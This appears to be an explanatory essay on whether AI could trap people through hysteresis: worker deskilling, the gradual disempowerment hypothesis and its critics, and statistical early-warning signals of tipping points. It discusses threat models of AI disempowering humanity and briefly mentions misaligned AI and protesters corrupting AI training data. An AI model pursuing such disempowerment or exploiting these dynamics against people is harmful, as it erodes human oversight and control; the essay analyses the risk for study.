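Work habits often last for months or years. If habits of AI use do too, the hysteresis loop is narrow or absent under these assumptions, and the more likely problem is that workers divide into skilled and dependent groups. But many jobs don't reward originality, so crowding could well be lower, which would widen the loop again.

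Another doubtful assumption is that the benefit of using AI doesn't depend on the user's skill. An expert can often give better instructions and catch more mistakes. Lambiotte tested the effect of relaxing this assumption by adding a fraction of the user's skill to the benefit of AI, in a version of the model with both crowding and random switching. The hysteresis loop was 0.24 wide without the addition, 0.14 when the fraction was 0.2, and 0.05 when it was 0.4. The trap is therefore most plausible for tasks in which the benefit of AI depends little on the user's skill.

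Tools that teach could also weaken the feedback. If a tool keeps its users' skill from falling below some minimum, however long they use it, anyone who stops using AI starts from at least that level instead of from zero. In Frigerio and colleagues' example with ρ = 1, a minimum of about 47 per cent of full expertise removes the loop. If a tool only slows the decline, Lambiotte's thresholds don't change, but a temporary advantage has to last longer to lock people in. The experiments so far suggest that better design can prevent harm more easily than produce gains. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people given feedback to help them decide what to hand over to AI did about as well on a later unaided test as people who had never had AI.

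People in these models also copy whoever earns more, without considering how they would fare if they switched. Real AI users might realise that they can't match a skilled colleague and so never try to return to unaided work, which would make the trap harder to escape. Others might foresee the loss and keep practising. Employers and professional bodies can also require practice. Park and colleagues simulated a rule that people do 20 per cent of their tasks without AI, with AI at 0.9. The rule nearly doubled average skill, but only from 0.16 to 0.31.

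The biggest limit on the argument is that AI can become widespread without hysteresis. If AI remains better than experts at a task, b stays above 1, people use AI because it benefits them more, and the threshold for return doesn't matter. They may still regret losing the skill, or want someone to be able to check AI's work, but hysteresis isn't what keeps them using AI.

The loop matters if AI later becomes worse for its users because access is cut off, prices rise or people stop trusting it. Suppose b falls from 1.2 to 0.6. In Lambiotte's main example, experts would earn 1 by working unaided, but people who have lost their skill stay with AI and earn 0.6. Anyone who stops using it earns almost nothing at first. Each of them would be better off if they could all get through the period of relearning. An employer or government could pay people while they retrain, and retraining is much easier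 if some experts remain to teach them.

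## Feedbacks between AI, labour income and political influence

People become less useful to employers when they lose the ability to work without AI. According to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, people who are no longer needed also lose political influence, and with it the means to slow their replacement.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures broadly serve people for two reasons. People steer them by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so a government that treats its people badly enough loses workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI ends that dependence, Kulveit and colleagues expect voting and consumer choice to lose influence as well.

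### The loops one at a time

The argument contains at least three loops. Each could in principle have two stable states at the same level of its driver.

| Loop | State | Driver | One stable state | The other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work and taxes | Share of national income paid for human work | Cost advantage of AI over workers | Most people live from work, and governments protect it | Few people do, and governments live off AI profits and favour replacement |
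| Official decisions | Officials' ability to judge and overrule AI advice | Advantage of AI advice in speed and quality | Officials decide often enough to stay competent | Officials approve advice they can't assess |
| Culture | Share of culture that people make | Low cost and appeal of AI-made content | People make most culture, and tastes favour it | AI makes most of it, and tastes have followed |

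In the feedback loop through work and taxes, employers replace workers with AI as it gets cheaper. The government then collects less from wages and more from AI profits, so it has less reason to fear a strike or keep workers content. Companies that profited from replacing workers have more money to spend on lobbying and shaping public opinion. The government then restrains them less, and more workers lose their jobs.

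Several balancing feedbacks resist this. Displaced workers still vote, and in the past new tasks and occupations have largely made up for those machines took over. Firms that dismiss workers also lose customers, but *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that this restrains layoffs only weakly, even when every firm foresees the fall in demand.

Suppose ten firms share a market equally. Replacing a worker with AI saves a firm $30,000 a year, but the worker then spends $40,000 less across all ten firms. Counting lost sales as lost profit, the firm gains $26,000 and the other nine together lose $36,000. If every firm replaces one worker, each ends up $10,000 worse off, but a firm that kept its worker would do even worse. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap*, a tax on capital income doesn't help, because it lowers profits without changing which choice is more profitable. A universal basic income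 raises living standards but leaves the incentive to automate unchanged.

The link from taxes to political influence is less certain. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz defends the gradual disempowerment hypothesis and thinks its proponents understate it, but he doubts that this link matters much, because many Americans pay no federal income tax and can still vote. He puts more weight on people's ability to strike, rebel or not turn up for work, which governments can ignore only once they no longer need the work.

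Officials, like other people who rely on AI, can lose the skill to work without it. Those who mostly approve AI recommendations get little practice at judging them, so they have more reason to approve the next one. Governments can counter this feedback by training staff and reserving some decisions for people.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models this loop formally. In the model, an institution's capacity to contest AI advice shrinks each year by 8 per cent multiplied by the share of decisions it delegates, and by a further 9 per cent if the capacity goes unused. Sahoo reports two stable states, with a threshold below which recovery is infeasible.

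The equation can't produce that result, because nothing in it raises capacity. Even if officials delegate only a tenth of their decisions and use their skills constantly, capacity still falls by 0.8 per cent a year towards zero. Sahoo finds that standard safeguards delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 but do not prevent it, because the model leaves out recruitment and training. A model in which practice restores capacity might have two stable states, as Lambiotte's model of individual skill does, but someone would have to show that.

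Sahoo's supporting data are also flawed. They give American federal spending on prevention as $150 billion in 2007, and also as about 86 per cent of all federal spending. The federal government spent about $2.7 trillion that year, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

In the cultural loop, people watch and read more AI-made material, and talk to AI systems more, as both get cheaper and more appealing. Their tastes adapt, which further increases demand. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* replies that people would remain the paying audience. It adds that people exploited by AI would visibly do badly, so others would copy those who were flourishing.

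*Also very rough response*, a forum thread in which the hypothesis's proponents answer that critique, objects that culture largely determines what consumers want. Even an audience with all the money could therefore end up paying for whatever it had learned to like. Another contributor to the thread doubts that the volume of content would decide the outcome. If AI can make content about as engaging as possible, groups that favour human control might need only 1 per cent of the resources to compete, and audiences could then choose content for its message.

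Both sides accept that one balancing feedback would disappear. A culture that made its members unproductive used to lose out to others because it depended on their work. Once AI does that work, such a culture could spread without this disadvantage.

### When a loop amplifies and when it tips

A reinforcing loop makes a change bigger, but usually by a limited amount. Suppose cheaper AI directly lowers labour's share of income by one point. Workers lose some influence, policy weakens, and the share falls by a further g points, where g is the *gain* of the loop. That fall causes another of g × g points, and so on. As long as g is below one, the total is

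1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

A gain of 0.5 turns the one-point fall into a total fall of two points, a gain of 0.8 into five, and a gain of 0.95 into 20. In each case the decline stops, and labour's share recovers if AI loses the advantage that started the decline. With a gain of one or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, and the decline continues by itself until something limits it, such as a change in the gain or labour's share reaching zero.

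Balancing feedbacks subtract from the gain. If a political backlash restores 0.3 points for every point lost, a gain of 0.8 becomes 0.5, and the total fall shrinks from five points to two.

The same arithmetic supports the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that the economy, the state and culture are more dangerous together than apart. Suppose each has its own feedback loop with a gain of 0.4, which turns a one-point loss into about 1.7 points. Suppose also that each point lost in one removes 0.2 points from each of the other two. The combined gain is then 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, so a one-point loss in all three grows to five points in each. With cross-effects of 0.3, the combined gain would reach one, even though each loop's own gain would still be 0.4.

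The gain can also change as the system moves, so a gain well below one today may not stay there. In the equation dx/dt = p + x − x³, the gain is the strength of the reinforcing term relative to the balancing one, or 1/(3x²). In the low state it is 0.33 when p is 0 and 0.84 when p is 0.38, and it reaches one at the fold. It stays above one through the middle of the range and drops below one again near the high state, which is why the system can settle there.

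The gain of a feedback loop can also fall. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models a loop in which automated work generates data, the data improve AI, and better AI automates more work. How far automation goes in the long run depends on how quickly extra data stop helping and how easily the economy can substitute one kind of task for another. If returns to data diminish strongly, a loop could start with a gain above one and still level off well short of full automation.

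Tipping requires a gain above one at some point, but nobody has measured the gain of any of these political or cultural loops. Any prediction that society will tip, or that it will absorb the change, therefore depends on an assumption about the gain.

### Weakened resilience and a triggering event

Disempowerment might also end abruptly, in a societal collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system with an "accumulative" path, in which many smaller harms weaken society's resilience until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

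Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake material has made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has destroyed trust in government. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments cannot organise a response because nobody believes them. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

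This scenario resembles what happened at Lake Apopka, with a cyberattack in place of the hurricane. In ecological terms, it is noise-induced tipping in a system whose basin of attraction has been shrinking. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, by contrast, no trigger is necessary, and the economy may keep growing while people lose influence over it.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 demonstrated. Interconnection explains why a failure would spread, but not why it would be permanent. The pandemic disrupted nearly every country, yet world output was back above its 2019 level by 2021. She leaves locating any threshold, and the modelling this requires, to later research.

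She points out that resistance can become part of a reinforcing feedback rather than a balancing one. When governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments may respond with more surveillance.

Contributors to the online forum LessWrong discuss a related idea called "disempowerment spirals", in which a threat damages people's capacity to respond to it, including their ability to notice the problem, coordinate and carry out a plan. A criminal gang taking over a city, for example, frightens witnesses and bribes the police, which makes the next crime easier. The city may be unable to recover long before the gang controls everything.

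The spiral also suggests how a loss of resilience could stay hidden. A city that hasn't tried to arrest the gang's leaders for years doesn't know whether its police still can. Similarly, a legislature might believe it could restrict AI whenever it wanted to, and learn otherwise only when it tried. Using a power regularly offers some protection, because a failed attempt would at least be visible.

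### The critics' case

The critics first argue that if wages vanish and AI systems own nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between easily copied systems might push those wages down to the cost of running them, leaving nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income heavily and distribute the proceeds. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* concludes that the economic argument points to extreme inequality between people, not to the disempowerment of everyone.

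The essay also argues that the few people at the top would be unlikely to lose power through inaction. The leaders of a handful of countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they are few enough to make a deal. The essay's guess is that universal disempowerment with well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

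Proponents reply in *Also very rough response* that legal ownership does not guarantee control. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. They also argue that living off capital is riskier than living off wages, because a worker who loses their savings can still earn money, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

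The royal example also supports the opposite view, as another contributor to the thread points out. English kings lost their power through open conflict, not through a smooth process that they failed to notice. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was beheaded, and James II was driven from the throne. If the history of monarchy is a guide, people notice when they are losing power and fight to keep it.

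On balance, the critics have a good case against the claim that everyone would be disempowered, but a much weaker one against the feedback loop through work and taxes. Most people own little capital. If a small elite kept control, the majority would still have lost their influence, and the elite would have a strong incentive to preserve that arrangement.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* describes two basins of attraction for AI alignment. If AI systems are aligned well enough to make real progress on alignment research, they will help produce better-aligned successors, which will make further progress. Otherwise, the research stalls. Gradual disempowerment seems most distinctive when AI is slightly misaligned for a long time, and if this argument is right, that condition may not last. The essay acknowledges that it might, for instance if people solved the technical problem and then chose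 not to make AI truthful.

Its author asks another good question in the thread. If the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another, and all three serve people fairly well now, why wouldn't they keep one another that way? They would in a system with two stable states, where the same feedbacks can keep a lake either clear or turbid. This doesn't refute the loops, but their proponents need to explain why AI would push society past a fold and not merely towards one.

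The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects "checks and balances forever", because AI systems in rival countries and companies are unlikely to unite against people. Mowshowitz answers that even without such an alliance, competition is enough for the hypothesis to hold if every company and government that keeps people in charge loses to one that doesn't. It is unclear how strong that pressure would be, since governments can restrain competition within their borders.

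Jedlička adds that countries will not all change in the same way. Europe has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government controls companies and public debate more tightly. A permanent global loss would require very different systems to fail together. Workers at risk from AI are also often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers of 1811. But people whose jobs depend on the AI industry could form a political bloc that defends it.

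Political opposition to AI may also start before mass unemployment does, because workers can lose bargaining power while they still have jobs. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how AI and work enter politics in 33 parliaments, notes that this happens as soon as an algorithm monitors them or their employer can compare their cost with a machine's.

But a backlash doesn't necessarily correct the problem. *What is Work For?* (2026) cites research linking exposure to automation with support for right-wing populist parties, which often do not back wider welfare payments. People can express anger about lost work by voting for these parties without regaining the income or influence that went with it. Such a backlash would subtract little from the feedback's gain and might even add to it.

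### Drift or tipping

The loops could do great damage without a critical transition. Suppose improvements in AI directly remove half a point of labour's share of income every year, and the political loop has a gain of 0.5, which doubles the loss to one point a year. The share then falls from 50 per cent to 10 in 40 years, with no fold and no year that stands out. In a society that tips, the share might fall from 50 per cent to 40 over 30 years, and then to the same 10 per cent in the next five.

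Labour income could vanish even without political feedback. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) derives a condition for this in an economy approaching full automation. Fewer tasks need people, but better tools and a more productive economy raise what people can earn from the tasks that remain. Labour income collapses only if the tasks that need people shrink faster than earnings from each remaining task grow. For example, if those tasks shrink to a hundredth, labour income halves if earnings from each rise 50-fold and doubles if they rise 200-fold.

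The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on tipping, because a driver that keeps getting stronger is enough. Tipping adds the claims that much of the change would come suddenly and that it would be hard to reverse. The case against relying on slowness depends on those claims, since people could watch a steady drift and undo it just by weakening the driver.

However, easing the driver may be impossible, because a country that taxed AI heavily to protect wages might lose business to countries that did not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it, which excludes dependence alone and temporary delegation. If competition kept the driver from ever falling, a gradual loss of influence could meet that standard without hysteresis.

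The claim that the loops amount to a critical transition is unproven. Proponents describe plausible reinforcing feedbacks, but no one has shown that the gain exceeds one, or that the same level of AI could sustain two different political orders. Kulveit and colleagues leave the question of thresholds open.

### Current readings

Labour's share of income is the obvious place to look for the reinforcing feedback. Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of American gross domestic income. Kulveit and colleagues give a labour share of about 60 per cent, but estimates of that size usually include part of what self-employed people earn. The two figures therefore differ because they measure different things, not because labour's share fell by ten points.

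AI may expose more kinds of work to automation than earlier technologies, which mainly threatened routine work. *What is Work For?* cites preliminary evidence that non-routine mental work is also exposed. But exposure measures what AI could do, not how many people have lost their jobs to it, so it is weak evidence that the feedback loop has already started.

There are also signs of balancing feedback. Jedlička points to hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and union strikes and bargaining, but judges these protests too small so far to halt AI's spread. The protests might grow even if AI destroys few jobs, because the political effect of layoffs depends more on whether people blame AI for them than on whether AI caused them.

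Governments have also begun to regulate AI. Jedlička contrasts binding rules in the European Union and China with a largely voluntary approach by the US federal government. Rules on safety or content may do little for wages, though, and so may barely weaken the loop through work and taxes. Limiting the growth of AI's capabilities would do more, because it would slow the driver.

None of these readings shows a threshold or rules one out. A labour share of half of national income is a round number and doesn't in itself mark a fold. Labour's share had been falling for decades before today's AI existed, and it also falls when profits rise for reasons unrelated to AI. A steady drift, a feedback loop with a gain of 0.5 and the approach to a fold could all produce the same share. The political response is equally ambiguous because balancing feedbacks can stay active right up to a fold.

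To estimate the gain of the feedback loop, researchers would need evidence that connects its steps. They could compare places where labour's share of income fell by different amounts for reasons unrelated to politics, and check whether policy later became less responsive to workers where the share fell more, and whether employers there then automated faster. Evidence of a second stable state would be harder to get. Researchers would need to find similar countries that had access to the same AI at the same cost but settled into different arrangements that lasted, or a country where AI became much more expensive but workers' income and influence did not recover.

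## Critical slowing down and how it is measured

As a system approaches a fold, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. This is called critical slowing down, and it changes the pattern of the system's ordinary fluctuations. Fluctuations in a variable such as labour's share of income might therefore show whether a society is drifting steadily or approaching a fold, which the variable's level often can't show.

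### Deriving the signal

In the equation dx/dt = p + x − x³, suppose a disturbance moves x a small distance u away from the lower stable state, x₀. Substituting x₀ + u for x gives

du/dt = (p + x₀ − x₀³) + (1 − 3x₀²)u − 3x₀u² − u³

The first bracket is zero because x₀ is an equilibrium. When u is small, u² and u³ are much smaller, and dropping them leaves

du/dt = −ru, where r = |1 − 3x₀²|

Here r is the recovery rate. After a time t, the fraction exp(−rt) of the disturbance remains. At the fold, x₀ is −0.577, so r is zero and the disturbance doesn't shrink.

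Outside the laboratory, small shocks hit a system all the time. Suppose they are random and independent of one another, and add σ² to the variance of x per unit of time. Then

lag-1 autocorrelation = exp(−r × interval between observations)

variance = σ² / (2r)

The first formula holds because each deviation is what remains of the previous one plus new shocks. The second holds because shocks add σ² to the variance per unit of time and recovery removes 2r times the current variance, so the variance settles where these two rates are equal.

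| Driver p | Stable state | Recovery rate | Autocorrelation at an interval of 0.5 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.25σ² |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.58σ² |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 2.6σ² |

The variance grows tenfold while the level changes by about a third, which is the reason to watch fluctuations instead of averages. But most of the increase comes late. At p = 0.30, more than three-quarters of the way from 0 to the fold, the variance has only slightly more than doubled.

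The most direct test for critical slowing down is to disturb the system slightly and time its recovery. Scheffer and colleagues point out that the disturbance can be too small to risk triggering a transition. But the test requires an isolated disturbance and a known resting state, and both are rare in large systems. Researchers therefore usually rely on the fluctuations that occur anyway.

### From a record to a warning

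*Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) applies the usual procedure to simulated data, where the right answer is known. In the model, grazing on a plant population increases over 1,000 time steps, and the population collapses at about step 970. *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* (Lenton, Livina and colleagues, 2012) applies much the same procedure to ice cores, a sediment core and the output of climate models. Almost every step of the procedure involved a choice that could create or hide a signal.

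The record has to end before the suspected shift, and its observations should be evenly spaced. Filling gaps by interpolation adds autocorrelation that was not in the system, because each interpolated value resembles its neighbours. Interpolated gaps late in a record can therefore create a false sign of slowing down, and those early in a record can hide a real one.

Ben-Yami, Skiba and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainties in critical slowing down indicators of observation-based fingerprints*, studied this problem in the sea temperature and salinity records that researchers use to track the Atlantic overturning circulation. As ships took more measurements, each average became more precise, so its variance fell for reasons unrelated to the ocean. To allow for measurement errors, Ben-Yami and colleagues generated many plausible versions of the temperature record. The evidence of slowing down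 remained but became less certain. The recovery rate fell significantly in 86 per cent of the versions when they left gaps in the data empty, and in 65 per cent when they used a dataset with the gaps filled in.

The time step of the data can also affect whether autocorrelation rises before a transition. In one of Lenton and colleagues' climate models, the Atlantic circulation was heading for collapse, but in yearly data the autocorrelation rose or fell depending on how they removed the trend. The atmosphere was causing short-lived year-to-year fluctuations unrelated to the threshold. When they averaged the data over five years, the autocorrelation rose consistently.

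The next step is to remove the trend, because a steady rise or fall makes neighbouring values similar regardless of the system's resilience. This is usually done by fitting a smooth curve and keeping only the deviations from it. If the curve is too stiff, part of the trend remains and can look like slowing down. A curve that is too flexible also removes the slow fluctuations that are evidence of slowing down. In the simulated grazing data, the standard deviation fell instead of rising when very flexible curves were used. In an Antarctic ice core covering the period before the end of the last ice age, the autocorrelation rose with flexible curves and fell with stiff ones. Lenton and colleagues could rule out the stiff curves because they visibly missed the trend, but a second measure of memory still fell.

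The researcher then chooses a window, often half the length of the record, computes the indicators inside it, and slides it forward one observation at a time. Longer windows make the estimates less erratic but leave fewer of them for detecting a change. In a Greenland ice core with only 132 data points, the direction of the trend in autocorrelation depended on the window and the smoothing. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) point out in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* that the method is also circular, because it treats the system as unchanging within each window in order to find out whether it is changing.

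Most studies summarise the trend with Kendall's τ. Across all pairs of values in the indicator series, τ is the share in which the later value is higher minus the share in which it is lower. A τ of 1 means the indicator always rises, and −1 means it always falls. Autocorrelation in the grazing data had a τ of 0.94, so the later value was higher in about 97 per cent of pairs.

Successive windows share nearly all their data, so an indicator can drift in one direction for a long time even if the system is stable. The standard significance test for τ assumes independent values. Boettiger and Hastings warn that with enough data the result will be significant whether or not there is a warning signal. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2020), in *Practical Guide of Using Kendall's τ*, recommend the Mann–Kendall test, which in its usual form makes the same assumption. They also note that τ depends on the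 window, the sampling rate and the length of the record, which makes it risky to compare values between studies.

A better test compares the original series with surrogate series, which are artificial records with the same variance and autocorrelation but no change in stability. The researcher generates perhaps 1,000 surrogates, puts each through the same procedure, and counts how many produce a trend as strong as the original's. For the grazing data, at most one in 1,000 did so for autocorrelation, about 7 per cent for standard deviation and 80 per cent for skewness. Only the trend in autocorrelation was significant at the common 5 per cent level, even though the collapse was certain to happen.

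The surrogates can also be wrong. Shuffling the observations destroys their natural autocorrelation, which makes an ordinary record look unusual. Ben-Yami and colleagues show that making surrogates of the indicator series instead of the original record also overstates significance. Klaus Lehnertz's *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems* (2024) treats passing a well-made surrogate test as necessary but not sufficient for reliable detection.

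With so many choices, a researcher could try different settings and report only those that give the strongest trend. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues and Lenton and colleagues instead repeated their analyses over a wide range of windows and smoothing curves. A signal that appears at only a few settings deserves little trust unless there is an independent reason to prefer them.

### Other indicators

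| Indicator | What it measures | Expected change before a fold |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | Speed of return after a disturbance | Falls towards zero |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | Resemblance between successive observations | Rises towards 1 |
| Variance | Size of the fluctuations | Rises |
| Spectral ratio | Strength of slow fluctuations relative to fast ones | Rises |
| Detrended fluctuation analysis | Memory over many time steps, usually 10 to 100 | Rises |
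| Skewness | Lopsidedness of the fluctuations | Shifts towards the other state |
| Flickering | Brief visits to the other state | Become more frequent |
| Spatial variance | Differences between places at one moment | Usually rises |
| Spatial correlation | Resemblance between neighbouring places | Rises in uniform systems, unpredictable on irregular networks |

Skewness comes from the u² term omitted from the derivation. At p = 0.30, x returns toward the stable state at a speed of 0.27 from 0.2 below it, but at only 0.085 from 0.2 above it. It therefore stays longer above the stable state, on the side nearer the border between the two basins, which skews the fluctuations. Larger shocks can also skew them, even when the driver does not change.

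Flickering occurs when shocks are strong enough to carry the system into the other basin and back. Unlike slowing down, it is evidence that a second state exists, but it can make variance misleading. In a second simulation by Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, with stronger shocks, the standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 of 10,000 and then declined, because by then the population was spending most of its time in the collapsed state. Someone watching only the standard deviation might have concluded that the danger was passing. *Echoes Before Collapse* (2025) describes a neural network trained to recognise flickering directly. On six model systems not used in training, the network distinguished flickering from a mere rise in variance better than variance did.

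Spatial indicators replace a long record with a snapshot of many places or people, which helps where nobody has kept records. They work best if all the places are alike. Masuda (2026) proves in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* that the expected variance across the members of a network is the sum of two parts, one from lasting differences between members and one from their fluctuations. Only the second part gives early warning of a transition. Suppose lasting differences contribute 4 and fluctuations 0.1. If the contribution from fluctuations grows tenfold, the total rises only from 4.1 to 5, and a small drop in the contribution from lasting differences could cancel that rise.

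Subtracting each member's baseline, measured well before the threshold, helps recover the signal. But spatial variance can't detect a fluctuation that moves every member by the same amount, because the differences between members don't change. Masuda finds that neither skewness nor correlation between neighbours changes in the same direction on all networks. In simulations, an indicator could even change in the opposite direction on the same network when a different driver pushed the system towards tipping.

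Another approach tests how variance grows. Near a fold, variance is proportional to one over the square root of the remaining distance, so it rises more and more steeply. The method in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) raises an alarm only when such a curve fits clearly better than a straight line. This addresses a serious weakness of Kendall's τ, which can be high even when there is no threshold. In simulations, a system with growing shocks and no threshold had an average τ of 0.87, higher than the 0.78 of a system approaching a fold. The new method flagged the first system in none of 100 runs and the second in all 100.

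That is a big improvement, but the test favoured the method because the variance in the false case grew linearly, which is the alternative the method tests against. The method might misclassify a case in which the shocks grew at an accelerating rate. It also used 100 observations at each of up to 50 levels of the driver, and its estimates of the fold's location varied widely between runs.

Researchers usually train machine-learning classifiers on thousands of simulated series, some of which tip. The classifiers can detect patterns that autocorrelation and variance miss, and Du Plessis and colleagues report that they often give earlier warnings. However, they are prone to false alarms on systems unlike those in their training data. Some assign a probability of 1 to tipping well before it happens, which is hard to interpret when the driver could still reverse.

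Two recent methods try to rely less on simulations that may not resemble the real system. *Learning from the past* (2024) trains a classifier on surrogates of real historical transitions, using data from shortly before each shift and from long before it. This requires past transitions of a similar kind. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) uses a trained model that adapts to examples supplied with the new problem. Du Plessis and colleagues say that, with this approach, models trained only on folds and similar thresholds can recognise noise-induced and rate-induced tipping with reasonable skill.

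### Four assumptions and what breaks without them

Du Plessis and colleagues list four assumptions behind the use of slowing down as a warning:

1. The system passes slowly through a bifurcation, a value of the driver at which a stable state loses its stability. A fold is one kind.
2. The random shocks are small and simple, typically independent of one another.
3. There are enough good data, taken often enough, to estimate the recovery rate.
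4. The system is close enough to the threshold for a standard equation to describe it, and the driver changes slowly and in a consistent direction.

They add that it is often unclear how to check whether a given system meets these conditions.

**Slow passage through a bifurcation.** Noise-induced tipping can happen without any change in the recovery rate, so there may be no trend to detect. Rate-induced tipping is less clear-cut. In the earlier example where the driver s slides the whole landscape sideways, the recovery rate at the stable state is 2 at every fixed value of s, so measuring it at those values would never reveal the danger. Dakos and colleagues nevertheless think, in their 2024 review, that some rate-induced tipping could give a warning while it is under way.

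The opposite error matters more for the argument about slow change, because a smooth and fully reversible change can produce the same signal. The system dx/dt = p − 0.1x − x³ has no reinforcing feedback and therefore no fold. Its recovery rate, 3x² + 0.1, falls from 2.9 at p = −1 to 0.1 at p = 0. Meanwhile, the autocorrelation at an interval of 0.5 rises from 0.23 to 0.95, and the variance for small shocks rises from 0.17σ² to 5σ². These signals are stronger than those in the last row of the table for the system with a fold, yet x never jumps, and lowering p returns x along the same path.

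The indicators measure only how strongly the system returns to its present state, so they give no information about other states it could move to. Even Masuda's stricter test gave a warning in 96 of 100 runs of a model in which a grazed population declines smoothly to zero. A warning therefore can't establish premise 3, that returning to the earlier state is harder than leaving it. That requires separate evidence of a second stable state.

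If the shocks get bigger, the variance rises even though the recovery rate stays the same. If each shock comes to resemble the one before, the autocorrelation rises instead. Comparing the two indicators can partly check for these changes. In the table, variance rises 2.3-fold when autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.65, so a fivefold rise in variance with the same rise in autocorrelation would suggest that the shocks had grown too. Ben-Yami and colleagues use a method that estimates the recovery rate while allowing the correlation between shocks to change.

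If the shocks to a system get smaller, they can hide the rise in variance that critical slowing down would otherwise cause. A sediment core from the tropical Atlantic records the abrupt end of a cold period about 11,600 years ago. Before the shift, autocorrelation rose under most analysis settings, but variance fell under all of them. Lenton and colleagues suggest that variance fell because the ice sheets had stabilised and were releasing meltwater less erratically.

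Large shocks cause a different problem, because the system may tip before the signal becomes strong. If σ is 0.1, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.16 at p = 0.38, but a push of 0.11 is enough to tip the system there. The system would almost certainly have tipped earlier, so nobody would observe the values in the last row of the table.

Detecting a rise in autocorrelation reliably requires enough good data. With 50 apparently independent observations in a window, an autocorrelation estimate is typically off by a little over 0.1, so a rise from 0.37 to 0.65 between two such windows could be chance. With 500 observations in each window, the error is about 0.04 and the rise would be clear.

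More observations don't help if they are too far apart. At an interval of 5 instead of 0.5, the three autocorrelations in the table become 0.00, 0.01 and 0.39. Until the system is very close to the fold, its state at one observation has almost no effect on its state at the next. The data must also measure a variable that slows down. Du Plessis and colleagues note that the most informative variable is often impossible to observe.

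**Closeness to the threshold and a steady driver.** This assumption matters most for predicting when a transition will happen, rather than only whether one is approaching. Near a fold, the square of the recovery rate falls linearly as the driver rises. Near a Hopf bifurcation, where a steady state gives way to regular cycles, the recovery rate itself falls linearly. Suppose a researcher measures recovery rates of 2 when the driver p is 0 and 1.32 when p is 0.2. Extrapolating to zero puts the threshold at 0.35 if it is a fold and at 0.59 if it is a Hopf bifurcation. The true threshold is a fold at 0.385, so even the estimate that assumes a fold is off by almost 10%, because the measurements were taken too far from the threshold.

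Real systems can depart from the line in other ways. A different part of the system may become the slowest to recover, or a smaller shift may happen first. The driver may also speed up, reverse or stop. If p levels off at 0.30, the recovery rate stays at 0.86 and the system never reaches the fold. Resilience would still have fallen, as the warning indicated, but a forecast of a transition based on that warning would be wrong.

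## How often the warning signals have been right

Premise 5, that no reliable warning arrives in time, can now be partly tested against the track record of early-warning signals. A signal can fail by not appearing before a transition (a miss) or by appearing when no transition follows (a false alarm). Researchers who study only systems that tipped can count misses but not false alarms, so a fair test also needs systems that did not tip.

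### Controlled experiments

The clearest successes come from laboratories, where experimenters can change the driver and repeat the experiment. For *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point Leading to Population Collapse*, Dai and colleagues (2012) grew budding yeast on sucrose. Yeast cells break sucrose down outside the cell, and most of the resulting sugar goes to neighbouring cells, so a population can feed itself when it is dense but starves when it is sparse. Each day they moved a small fraction of each culture into fresh food. The smaller the fraction, the harder it was for the yeast to persist. *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions*, a later reanalysis of the data, puts the threshold for collapse at a 1,600-fold dilution.

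Dai and colleagues mapped the stable states by experiment instead of assuming them. Fluctuations in density grew larger and lasted longer as the dilution approached the threshold, as the theory predicts. Because they had many replicate populations, they could measure the variation between cultures under the same conditions rather than estimate it from a single record.

In *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system* (2012), Veraart, Faassen and colleagues directly measured how quickly a population of cyanobacteria recovered from small disturbances. Cyanobacteria need light for photosynthesis, but strong light damages them. A dense population protects itself by shading, but collapses when the light passes a critical level. The population recovered more slowly as the light approached that level, and the autocorrelation of its ordinary fluctuations also rose. The researchers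 concluded that chance prevents anyone from predicting when a system will tip, but that such indicators might be used to rank systems from resilient to fragile.

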